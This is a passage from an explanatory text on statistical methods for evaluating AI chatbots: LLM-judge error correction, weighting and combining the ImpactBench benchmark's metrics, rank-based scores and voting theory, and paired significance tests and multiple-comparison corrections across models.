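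The judge agreed with the experts' majority vote more often than the experts agreed with each other, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a majority vote cancels out some individual errors. If five experts each have an independent 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, two of them agree 68% of the time, while the majority is right 94% of the time. A judge no better than one of these experts would agree with the majority 77% of the time. An evaluator could compare the judge with the experts more fairly by checking how often each expert agrees with the majority of the others.

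Both corrections assume that the human labels are correct, so they reproduce the humans' mistakes. Suppose a judge is perfect and a model's true pass rate is 90%, but the expert who labels the calibration set is wrong at random 15% of the time. The expert would pass 78% of the conversations. Measured against these labels, the judge appears to have a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.39, and the Rogan-Gladen formula changes its accurate estimate of 90% to 78%.

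Careful labelling can reduce mistakes of this kind, but some disagreements are about values. Two experts may read a conversation equally carefully and differ over how much help a struggling student should get before the model is doing the work for them. There may then be no true verdict, and the evaluator has to decide what the corrected rate should estimate. It could be the share of conversations that most experts would pass, or the average share of experts who would pass a conversation. If three out of five experts pass each conversation, the first rate is 100% and the second is 60%.

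The second choice keeps the experts' disagreement visible. Prediction-powered inference can estimate the resulting pass rate directly because it accepts fractional human labels such as 0.6, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula needs every conversation to be either a pass or a failure. With either choice, the result reflects the judgement of experts like those on the panel, and a panel from a different profession or culture might give a different result.

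The outside experts also doubted whether some of the conversations tested the right thing, a problem that correcting the judge's errors can't fix. In 33 assessments of whether the example conversations properly tested their metric, they answered yes 20 times and no three times, and were unsure ten times.

### A benchmark that every model failed

One ImpactBench benchmark, listed in the results as Spillunder Effect, tests whether models intrude on users' planning with their own judgement. Its seven negative metrics cover 420 conversations across the ten models, and the judge found the unwanted behaviour in every one, giving a pass rate of 0.0%. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say the rubric and verdicts need an audit before anyone can attribute the whole result to a weakness shared by the models.

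By the rule of three, no passes in 420 unrelated conversations would put the judge's pass rate below about 0.7%, so sampling error is not the main concern here. The models may really behave this way whenever a user asks for help with a plan. Or the definition may be so broad that any useful suggestion counts as intrusion, or the judge may answer "present" whatever the conversation contains. In that last case, the judge's sensitivity on these metrics is 0 and its specificity is 1, so $J$ is 0. The Rogan-Gladen formula would then divide zero by zero, because the verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

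The lack of any variation is suspicious. In the repeated-judging check, the three runs differed on 10% of conversations from negative metrics, which suggests borderline cases are fairly common. A judge with a specificity of 0.99 would mistakenly pass about four of 420 true failures on average, and would pass none only about 1.5% of the time.

An audit could start by giving the judge conversations written so that the behaviour is clearly absent, such as one where the model only asks what the user wants to do first. If the judge still answers "present", either the definition or the judge is at fault. Experts could then label a sample of the 420 real conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they also find the behaviour in nearly all of them, they would still need to decide whether the definition describes something harmful or ordinary help with planning.

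## Combining metrics and benchmarks into one score

A model that has been through ImpactBench has 809 pass rates, each subject to chance and to the judge's errors. Few readers will compare ten models on 809 numbers apiece, so evaluators combine them, usually as a weighted average. If model $j$ has pass rate $\hat p_{jm}$ on metric $m$, its combined score over $M$ metrics is

$$S_j = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\hat p_{jm}, \qquad w_m \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m = 1.$$

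If one metric has twice the weight of another in the combined score, a one-point gain on the first offsets a two-point loss on the second. A plain average gives each of the $M$ metrics a weight of $1/M$, so a point on a metric about pet names counts as much as a point on a metric about suicide risk.

### Choosing the weights

The table shows four common choices. Here $n_m$ is the number of conversations on metric $m$, $n$ is the total number of conversations, $B$ is the number of benchmarks, and $M_b$ is the number of metrics in the benchmark that contains metric $m$.

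| Weights | Weight of one metric | What counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | $n_m/n$ | Every conversation |
| Equal-metric | $1/M$ | Every metric |
| Equal-benchmark | $1/(B \times M_b)$ | Every benchmark |
| Importance | Set by the evaluator | Whatever the evaluator decides |

In ImpactBench, pooled and equal-metric weights are the same because every model has six conversations on every metric. The Stanford taxonomy, a list of potential harms from chatbots, supplies 109 of the 349 negative metrics and KORA supplies 74, so together they have more than half of the pooled weight. Equal-benchmark weighting instead gives 4% to each of the 25 benchmarks that have negative metrics, so the only negative metric in the Positive Alignment benchmark counts as much as all 109 in the Stanford taxonomy.

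Pooling metrics gives more weight to benchmarks that divide their subject more finely, since splitting one metric into three triples its influence. If benchmarks are weighted equally instead, a subject gains weight with each additional benchmark written about it. At least five of the 25 benchmarks deal mainly with the user's independence in thinking, learning or planning, so that subject has at least 20% of the equal-benchmark weight. The same five benchmarks have 13% of the pooled weight.

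An evaluator who sets importance weights makes the value judgement explicit. To estimate harm in real use, the evaluator should weight each metric in proportion to how often the situation it tests arises, multiplied by how much harm a failure causes. Suppose one situation arises in one conversation out of 100 and a failure causes one unit of harm, while another arises in one out of 10,000 and a failure causes 1,000 units. The products are 0.01 and 0.1, so the rarer situation gets 91% of the weight. Both frequency and harm are hard to estimate, because a stress test does not measure how often situations arise and experts disagree about harm. Evaluators should publish the weights before seeing the results, since they could otherwise choose weights that favour a particular model.

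### How the weights change ImpactBench's ranking

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues use pooled weights for their main results and check them with weights that count every benchmark equally. On the positive metrics, the ten models rank in the same order under both weightings. On the negative metrics, GPT-5.6 Luna ranks second with 66.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 ranks fourth with 63.6% under pooled weights, but the two swap places under equal weights, with Sonnet at 59.3% and Luna at 58.5%.

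The benchmarks below account for much of the change. The last two columns show roughly how many points each one adds to Luna's lead, calculated from pass rates rounded to whole percentages.

| Benchmark | Negative metrics | Luna | Sonnet | Pooled | Equal-benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford taxonomy | 109 | 81% | 76% | +1.6 | +0.2 |
| WeVal | 33 | 69% | 59% | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| KORA | 74 | 71% | 69% | +0.4 | +0.1 |
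| Cog Bias | 3 | 56% | 89% | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| Positive Alignment | 1 | 50% | 83% | −0.1 | −1.3 |

Sonnet's lead is fragile because it depends on a metric with only six conversations per model. On this metric, the only negative one in Positive Alignment, Sonnet passed five conversations and Luna passed three. If Luna had also passed five, its equal-benchmark rate would have been about 59.8%, and Luna would have stayed ahead of Sonnet. A rate from six conversations can have a standard error of 20 points, so this metric alone can give an equal-benchmark score a standard error of 0.8 points, compared with less than 0.1 for a pooled score.

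Another check is to leave out one benchmark at a time. If benchmark $b$ has weight $w_b$ and the model's pass rate on it is $\hat p_b$, the score without it is

$$S^{(-b)} = \frac{S - w_b\,\hat p_b}{1 - w_b}.$$

On the positive metrics, GPT-5.6 Terra leads Luna by 75.1% to 74.9%, a difference of about six conversations out of 2,760. Leaving out either KORA or the Stanford taxonomy puts Luna ahead. Terra passed about 13 more of KORA's 336 positive conversations than Luna, so without them Luna leads by about seven. The bootstrap also did not clearly separate the two models on these metrics. On the negative metrics, Terra leads by 68.4% to 66.3% and stays ahead whichever single benchmark is left out.

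The removal test can't show how the ranking would change if the suite included other benchmarks. But some pairs of models stay in the same order under any benchmark weights. Terra did at least as well as DeepSeek V4 Flash on all 25 benchmarks with negative metrics, so no weighting of those benchmarks could put DeepSeek ahead. Luna and Sonnet each beat the other on several, so their order depends on the weights.

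### Why positive and negative metrics have separate scores

Across all ten models, the pass rate was 68.7% on positive metrics and 53.1% on negative ones. Every model did better on the positive metrics, by 6.3 points (Grok 4.6) to 29.4 points (DeepSeek V4 Flash). Pass rates also varied much more between models on the negative metrics, which measure how well a model avoids bad behaviour. Positive rates ran from 59.2% to 75.1%, a range of 15.9 points, and negative rates from 29.8% to 68.4%, a range of 38.6 points.

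Pooling all 809 metrics would hide this. A gain of 7.6 points on the positive metrics would cancel out a loss of 10 points on the negative ones. Grok 4.6, which passes 70.5% on the positive metrics and 64.3% on the negative ones, would score 67.8%. An imaginary model with rates of 80% and 52% would score 67.9%, although it would fail nearly half of its negative conversations. A model that displayed every behaviour, good and bad, would pass all of the positive metrics and none of the negative ones. It would score 57%, higher than three of the ten real models.

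A metric's effect on the ranking also depends on how much the models differ on it. Negative metrics are 43% of the total, but they would account for nearly two thirds of the 26-point gap between the best and worst combined scores. The benchmark on which every model scored 0% lowers all the scores but can't change their order.

The two polarities rank the models in almost the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 (1 means identical orders). Adding them together would therefore change this ranking very little. But the combined score wouldn't show how often a model misbehaves, for example that DeepSeek failed 70% of its negative conversations.

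Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against concluding from the 15.6-point gap that avoiding harm is harder for models than doing good, because the positive and negative metrics test different behaviours. Adding easy negative metrics to a benchmark could close the gap. The negative pass rate was also higher than the positive one in six of the 25 benchmarks with both kinds of metric. Models passed 84.0% of the positive conversations and 23.7% of the negative ones in Legal Bench, but 60.6% and 79.2% in Name Bias.

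The scoring rule may also create some of the gap. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of showing a behaviour in each of six turns, and the judge answers "present" if it appears even once. The behaviour then appears in 74% of conversations, so the pass rate is 74% if the behaviour is good and 26% if it is bad, even though the model shows it equally often in both cases. Interpretive clauses can soften this effect. A judge that reports behaviours too readily would also widen the gap.

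### When strengths cannot make up for weaknesses

In a weighted average, excellent legal advice can offset encouraging a user's self-harm. Some rules prevent this. The worst-metric rule scores a model by its lowest pass rate, $\min_m \hat p_{jm}$. The all-pass rule scores it by the probability that it passes every metric. If a model has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent metrics, it passes all ten with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

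The metrics are unlikely to be independent. If the same situations cause all the failures, the all-pass rate could be as high as 95%, and if no two failures coincide, it would be 50%. To measure the all-pass rate directly, an evaluator has to judge every conversation on every metric, whereas ImpactBench judges each conversation on only one. The rate also falls as a test includes more metrics. A model with a 99% chance of passing each of 809 independent metrics would pass them all only 0.03% of the time, so evaluators can't use all-pass rates to compare models tested on different numbers of metrics.

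The worst-metric rule is very sensitive to chance. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 90% on each of 349 metrics and an evaluator runs six conversations on each. The probability that at least one metric will show a pass rate of 50% or lower is 99.6%. The rule is just as sensitive to faulty metrics. All ten ImpactBench models would score zero because of the Spillunder Effect benchmark, whose rubric and verdicts still need an audit.

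A geometric mean multiplies the pass rates, each raised to the power of its weight, so a low rate lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average. With equal weights, rates of 90% and 40% have an ordinary average of 65% and a geometric mean of 60%. A single rate of zero makes the score zero.

Minimum standards are usually more practical. The evaluator chooses a few behaviours that matter too much to trade away, tests each one thoroughly, and requires the lower end of the confidence interval for its pass rate to be above a threshold. A weighted average can then rank the models that meet every standard. Testing against minimum standards takes far more data than ImpactBench has for each metric. To show with 95% confidence that a pass rate is above 95%, an evaluator needs at least 59 conversations without a failure.

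### Scores based on ranks

Pass rates all have the same scale, but many evaluations combine results in different units, such as accuracy and response time. Rank-based scores avoid the problem by using only the order of the models on each metric. The mean win rate is the average share of the other models that a model beats. With $K$ models and no ties,

$$W_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{number of models that } j \text{ beats on metric } m}{K-1}.$$

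Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a widely used testing framework, made this score popular. Its developers chose the score because HELM's tests used different metrics with different scales, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026). They later returned to an average score for a new leaderboard, described in *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025), because a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison and because tiny differences in scores can reverse ranks.

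Another model can affect the result. In a small example, model A beats B and B beats C on three metrics, while B beats C and C beats A on two others.

| Model | Wins on each of the three metrics | Wins on each of the two metrics | Mean win rate without C | Mean win rate with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beats B and C | Beats neither | 60% | 60% |
| B | Beats C | Beats A and C | 40% | 70% |
| C | Beats neither | Beats A | – | 20% |

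A beats both B and C on the same three of the five metrics, and B beats C on all five. Adding C to a comparison of A and B moves B from second place to first, because B gains five wins and A gains only three. One could defend this result, since C finishing between B and A on two metrics may mean that A is far behind B on those metrics. But this way of scoring would also let B's developer overtake A by entering a slightly worse copy of B.

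Ranks also leave out the size of a lead. On ImpactBench's negative metrics, Luna beats Sonnet on 11 benchmarks, loses on eight and ties on six. Luna leads on a head-to-head count, but Sonnet leads on the equal-benchmark average because some of its wins are much larger.

Win rates have the advantage of being harder to manipulate than average scores. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training to put it at the top of a leaderboard, assuming it would get a perfect score on those tasks and its other scores would not change. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median number of tasks needed was 13 under an average score and 22 under mean win rate. On the knowledge test MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the medians were 16 and 44.5. In an average, a large gain on one task can make up for small deficits on many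 others, but a win rate gives no extra credit for winning by a wide margin. Most of these models start far from the top, and only about 1% of the BIG-Bench Hard models could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer under an average score, compared with about 0.5% under mean win rate.

### What voting theory adds

Combining rankings is an old problem in the theory of voting, with models as the candidates and metrics as the voters. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

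- It produces a consistent order whatever the individual rankings are.
- It ranks A above B whenever every voter does.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two.

Mean win rate breaks the last condition, as the example with C shows. Majority voting between pairs of models satisfies it but can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An average of pass rates avoids both problems because it uses the sizes of the differences as well as the ranks, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to it directly. However, it assumes that a one-point difference is comparable across metrics.

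*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treated accuracy, response time and answer length as three voters ranking the models in HELM's results for MMLU. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. The paper found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding one model to a ranking based on average ranks reversed the order of two others.

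These counts show that the problems can arise in most subjects, but not that they usually do. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of subject, metrics and three to five models, majority voting gave a consistent order 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The order was always consistent when all three metrics measured accuracy, but only 81% of the time when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency.

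Gordienko and colleagues explain the pattern with conditions that guarantee a consistent majority ranking. One is that the models can be arranged along a line, for example from small to large, so that each metric's ranking peaks at one point and falls with distance on either side. This guarantee requires an odd number of metrics. When no consistent ranking exists, they suggest checking whether one model beats all the others. If none does, the evaluator can report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, 40 of 80 datasets gave a full ranking, another 21 gave a single winner and 18 gave a shortlist.

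When metrics conflict, a shortlist may reflect the results more accurately than a ranking. But *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that most earlier schemes for benchmarking optimization algorithms aim for a complete ranking.

### Letter grades

The "AI Nutrition Label" on ImpactBench's public website converts scores into letter grades. Luna's overall score of 0.71 earns a B-, and Sonnet's 0.69 earns a C+. These scores match a pooled average over all 809 metrics (71.2% for Luna and 68.9% for Sonnet), so the overall grade appears to combine the two polarities that the main results keep separate.

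Grades are easy to read, but they exaggerate small differences near a boundary and hide larger ones within a grade. Luna's B- and Sonnet's C+ are about two points apart, and both models would score 65.4% if the score gave equal weight to each benchmark and to each polarity. Readers may also assume the wrong scale, since 71% would be a C- in many American schools.

The label also grades the two models in nine categories. Sonnet has the higher grade in four, including an A against Luna's B for avoiding sexual and intimate behaviour. Luna has the higher grade in three, including a B+ against Sonnet's C for avoiding toxicity, and they tie in two. Both get a D- for promoting agency, which a reader would not expect from either overall grade. A website that uses grades should print the score and its confidence interval next to each grade, publish the grade boundaries, and mark any model whose interval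 crosses one.

### One score or a profile

People choosing a model need some way to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses. If an evaluator publishes only a table of results, readers will weigh the results themselves, probably less carefully and without writing down how. A single score with fixed weights also helps hold developers accountable, because it shows whether a new version is better overall and makes it harder for a company to advertise only the three categories in which its model leads. An average over thousands of conversations is also much more precise than the result for any one metric.

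The argument for reporting a profile instead of one score is that the best model often depends on the purpose. GLM-5.2 is ninth of ten on ImpactBench's pooled positive metrics, but it leads the Creativity Support Index, where it passed 87 of 96 conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues compared how each benchmark ranked the models with how the remaining benchmarks ranked them. For positive metrics, the median correlation was 0.73, with a range from −0.57 to 0.98. The lowest correlation was for the Financial benchmark, where models that did well elsewhere tended to do badly. The best model also varies across capability tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average in Xu and colleagues' results, although other models beat it on at least four of the five tests. Milletarì and Kundu note that no model consistently came first across all the areas of Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks.

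A profile of 809 pass rates would be too noisy and too long for most readers, so even a profile requires some averaging. A sensible compromise is to publish separate positive and negative scores for each benchmark, plus a combined score with weights that are fixed in advance but that readers can change. A school choosing a tutoring assistant could then require a minimum standard on self-harm and sexual content, give most of the remaining weight to learning, and ignore the legal metrics. The evaluator could also report each model's highest and lowest rank across several reasonable sets of weights. On ImpactBench's negative metrics, Terra would rank first under both pooled and equal-benchmark weights, while Luna and Sonnet would each range from second to fourth.

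## Testing whether one model beats another

Even after an evaluator has fixed the weights, a model can come out ahead by luck. The evaluator can test for this with a confidence interval for the difference between the two pass rates. If the 95% interval excludes zero, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. The same test can be reported as a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good.

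Readers often compare the two models' separate intervals instead, and assume that there is no clear difference if they overlap. Suppose model A passes 760 of 1,000 conversations and model B passes 720 of a different 1,000. Their intervals are 73.4% to 78.6% and 69.2% to 74.8%, which overlap by more than a point. But the standard error of the difference between separate samples is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2},$$

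or 1.96 points here, so the interval for the 4-point difference runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points and excludes zero.

When two models' pass rates have equal standard errors, a gap of 2.8 standard errors is significant at the 5% level, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9. Requiring that the intervals not overlap cuts the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.6% and misses many real differences. Intervals that don't overlap do show a significant difference, but overlap doesn't rule one out.

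### Comparing models on the same scenarios

If both models face the same scenarios, the evaluator can subtract one result from the other on each scenario and analyse the differences. This is a paired comparison. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two models' results. The standard error becomes

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}.$$

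A positive $r$ means that the models tend to do worse on the same scenarios. An unusually hard set of scenarios then lowers both pass rates, and much of that effect cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with no correlation. A negative correlation would increase it.

Suppose models A and B had faced the same 1,000 scenarios, with these results:

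| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 643 | 117 |
| A fails | 77 | 163 |

The pass rates are still 76% and 72%, and the correlation is 0.5. If $b$ is the number of scenarios that only A passed and $c$ the number that only B passed, the paired standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{1000}\sqrt{194 - 1.6} = 1.4 \text{ points}.$$

The interval narrows to between 1.3 and 6.7 points. Miller asks evaluators to publish the correlation along with each pair's difference and standard error, because readers can't work out the paired standard error from two separate scores.

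Miller's example understates the reduction in variance. For two models with evenly spread scores and a correlation of 0.5, it gives a reduction of a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the paper's own formula gives a half, from 1/6 to 1/12.

That example also has no noise between runs. In a conversation test with one run per scenario, this noise weakens the correlation between the models' results. If their chances of passing have a correlation of 0.5 and are evenly spread from 0% to 100%, their results have a correlation of only 1/6, so pairing cuts the variance by a sixth. Averaging several runs of each scenario raises the correlation, which increases this reduction.

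In real tests, pairing two models' results by question makes comparisons usefully more precise, though the gain varies. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Pairing lowered the standard error of the difference between two models from about 1.6 points to 1.3, cutting the variance by more than a third.

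A bootstrap can also be paired. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions under six conditions, such as with no outside information or with retrieved medical articles. They drew 1,000 resamples of 200 questions and used the same resamples for every model and condition. If a resample contained an unusual number of hard questions, every model was scored on them, so the differences between models varied less than the scores did, a benefit that would have been lost if each model had its own resamples.

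The published intervals don't show which differences are significant. Average accuracy was 73.5% (interval 67.7% to 79.2%) with no outside information and 76.0% (70.5% to 81.4%) with simple retrieval. These intervals largely overlap, but each is an average of the intervals for the 34 individual models, so neither is an interval for the average accuracy or for the difference between the two averages. Wind and colleagues describe the differences without testing them, although they could easily have used the shared resamples to calculate intervals for the differences.

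### Paired comparisons with clusters

Pairing removes difficulty that the two models share, but clusters can still matter if one model is better than the other at a whole metric. If $d_i$ is A's result minus B's on scenario $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average difference, Miller's clustered version is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired, clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clusters}}\Big(\sum_{i \text{ in cluster}} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

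For example, two models face four metrics with six scenarios each. A passes three more scenarios than B on the first metric, one more on the second and the same number on the other two, and B never passes a scenario that A fails. A's lead is 4 out of 24, or 16.7 points. The sums inside the brackets are 2, 0, −1 and −1, their squares add up to 6, and the standard error is $\sqrt{6}/24$, or 10.2 points. Ignoring the clusters would give 7.6 points and make the lead look significant, when most of it comes from one metric. (Four clusters are again too few for a real test.)

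### Small samples

These formulas rely on the normal approximation, which can declare a winner on very little evidence. If A passes six out of six conversations and B passes three out of six, the usual interval for the difference runs from 10 to 90 points. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation instead. For separate samples, it has three steps:

1. Draw a few thousand possible true rates for each model from its Beta posterior, which is Beta(7, 1) for A and Beta(4, 4) for B if the prior is uniform.
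2. Subtract B's draws from A's.
3. Take the middle 95% of the differences.

The resulting interval runs from −3 to 74 points. A is ahead in about 97% of the draws, which is the probability that A is really better, given the prior. The uniform priors treat the two models' rates as unrelated before the test, which may exaggerate the likely gap between two versions of the same model.

The paired version also has to estimate the correlation. It gives each scenario a hidden score for each model, drawn from a pair of normal distributions with correlation $\rho$:

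$$\begin{pmatrix} a_i \\ b_i \end{pmatrix} \sim \mathrm{Normal}\left(\begin{pmatrix} \Phi^{-1}(\theta_A) \\ \Phi^{-1}(\theta_B) \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}\right).$$

A model passes when its hidden score is above zero. The average scores are set using $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, so that the models pass with probabilities $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. Bowyer and colleagues draw 10,000 combinations of $\theta_A$, $\theta_B$ and $\rho$ from their priors, weight each by how probable it makes the observed results, and resample according to the weights.

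In simulations with 3 to 100 questions, the paired and unpaired Bayesian intervals had close to their stated coverage, while the usual interval and the bootstrap had coverage well below theirs in the smaller tests. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the paired version because it is more robust to a wrong prior.

An exact paired test is simpler and needs no prior. It ignores the scenarios on which the models agree and treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss. An ImpactBench metric has six scenarios, so a difference is significant at the 5% level only if the models disagree on all six and every disagreement favours the same model. The probability of six disagreements all favouring the same model by chance is $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or 3.1%. For five disagreements, it is 6.3%. Nearly every comparison of two models on a single ImpactBench metric is therefore inconclusive.

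### How many conversations a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of conversations per model is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the true gap. $V$ is $2p(1-p)$ for separate samples and $2p(1-p)(1-r)$ for paired ones. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Near a pass rate of 75%, the formula gives these sizes:

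| True gap | Separate conversations per model | Shared scenarios, $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 7,350 | about 3,700 |
| 5 points | about 1,180 | about 590 |
| 10 points | about 290 | about 150 |

Clustering raises the number of scenarios needed. If the scenarios come in groups of six and the paired differences have a correlation of 0.1 within a group, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 5,500 shared scenarios instead of 3,700.

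When the number of scenarios can't grow, repeated runs can help. Miller replaces $V$ with $\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B$. Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the difference between the models' chances of passing, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the models' average run variances, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of runs. With 198 questions of evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest gap detectable with 80% power from 12.9 points to 6.8. (Miller's figures are 13.2 and 7.5, because they carry over the slip in the variance. The same slip turns 727 questions into 969 in an example with a 3-point gap.)

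A larger gap on a small test can be weaker evidence than a smaller gap on a large one. Another of Miller's examples compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three tests. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on 164 coding questions and by 2.7 points on 2,500 multilingual questions in 250 clusters, while Galleon leads by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics questions. Dreadnought leads on two of the three tests, but only Galleon's lead is statistically significant.

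### The comparison of Terra and Luna

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested one pair of models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, using the cluster bootstrap with the same resampled metrics for both. Terra led by 0.2 points on positive metrics, with a 95% interval of −1.3 to 1.7, and by 2.1 points on negative metrics, where the interval of 0.4 to 3.8 excludes zero.

Terra's lead on the negative metrics is significant only because the comparison is paired. Treating each model's 2,094 negative conversations as a separate sample of unrelated conversations would give a margin of ±2.8 points. The paired bootstrap gives a narrower margin of ±1.7 points, even though it allows for clustering.

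The result on the positive metrics doesn't show that the models are equally good. Its interval implies a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a test of this size would detect a true gap of 1 point only about a quarter of the time. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe both intervals as exploratory and unadjusted for multiple comparisons.

### Many comparisons at once

Ten models make $10 \times 9/2 = 45$ pairs, or 90 comparisons over the two polarities. If all ten were equally good, an evaluator who made all 90 comparisons at the 5% level would find 4.5 false differences on average. The probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests is the family-wise error rate.

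Mandujano Reyes ran 2,000 simulations of four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Uncorrected tests of the six pairs gave at least one false positive in 19.2% of the simulations. The figure would have been 26.5% if the tests were independent, but tests that share models and questions tend to give false positives in the same simulations.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, and in the same simulation it lowered the false positive rate to 4.2%. Another option is to first run an omnibus test, a single test of whether all the models are equal, and compare pairs only if it is significant. One such test, an analysis of variance that accounted for the shared questions, had a false positive rate of 5.2%.

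On the MMLU-Pro data, five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. Only two of those three were significant under a mixed-effects model, because the third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. The choice between two reasonable analyses can therefore change the result for a borderline pair.

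For 45 pairs, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/45, or about 0.0011, which requires a gap of 3.26 standard errors instead of 1.96. The interval for Terra's lead on the negative metrics is 3.4 points wide, so its standard error is roughly $3.4/(2 \times 1.96)$, or 0.87 points. The lead is 2.4 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.016. The corrected interval runs from −0.7 to 4.9 points, which includes zero, so the lead would no longer be statistically significant.

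One reply is that a single comparison chosen in advance needs no correction, however many other models are on the leaderboard. A school that uses Luna and is considering a switch to Terra needs only that comparison, and could specify it before seeing any results. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues can't fully rely on this argument, because they chose the pair after seeing the results, for its similar pass rates. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, argues that a correction has to cover every comparison made, including unreported ones.

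Still, correcting for all 45 pairs is probably too strict here. The tested pair had similar scores, and picking such a pair does not make a false positive much more likely, as picking the pair with the largest gap would have. If the two reported tests were the only ones, the Bonferroni limit would be 0.025 and Terra's lead on the negative metrics would still be significant. That lead is moderate evidence for a small difference. But a reader who scans the whole ranking for significant gaps is making all 45 comparisons and needs the stricter limit.

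### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false positive, so it misses many real differences when there are many tests. Holm's method limits that chance to the same level but misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with $0.05/m$ for $m$ tests, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first one above its limit.

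The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls something else, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of the declared differences that are false. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05 \times k/m$, and declares the first $k$ differences significant. With five tests, the methods work like this:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
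|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The Bonferroni correction gives one significant difference, Holm gives two and Benjamini-Hochberg gives four. Benjamini-Hochberg gives more because it allows some false discoveries. An evaluator who declares 40 differences at a 5% false discovery rate should expect up to about two of them to be false. That is acceptable for a leaderboard with dozens of pairs, but less so when one false claim could lead a hospital to buy the wrong model.

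*APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all 36 pairs of nine models, using paired differences on about 160 tasks. The gap remained significant for 34 pairs. In each of the other two, the models were adjacent in the ranking. Muse Spark 1.1 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.2 points (−2.9 to 5.1), and GLM-5.2 led Grok 4.5 by 1.9 points (−1.6 to 5.4).

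*evalci* applied Holm's method to nine models' MMLU scores, again over 36 pairs. Three pairs of neighbouring models were not significantly different, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Holm's method never gives a pair a lower adjusted p-value than a pair with stronger evidence, so pairs can have the same adjusted p-value even when the strength of their evidence differs.

### Uncertain ranks

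Pairwise tests also give a range for each model's rank. A model's best plausible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst plausible rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it. If the tests control the family-wise error rate over all pairs at 5%, all the ranges are correct at once with at least 95% probability.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues don't give intervals for the other 44 pairs. If every pair had the same standard error on the negative metrics as Terra and Luna, any gap above 2.8 points would be significant under the Bonferroni limit for 45 pairs.

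| Model | Negative pass rate | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% | 1–2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% | 1–4 |
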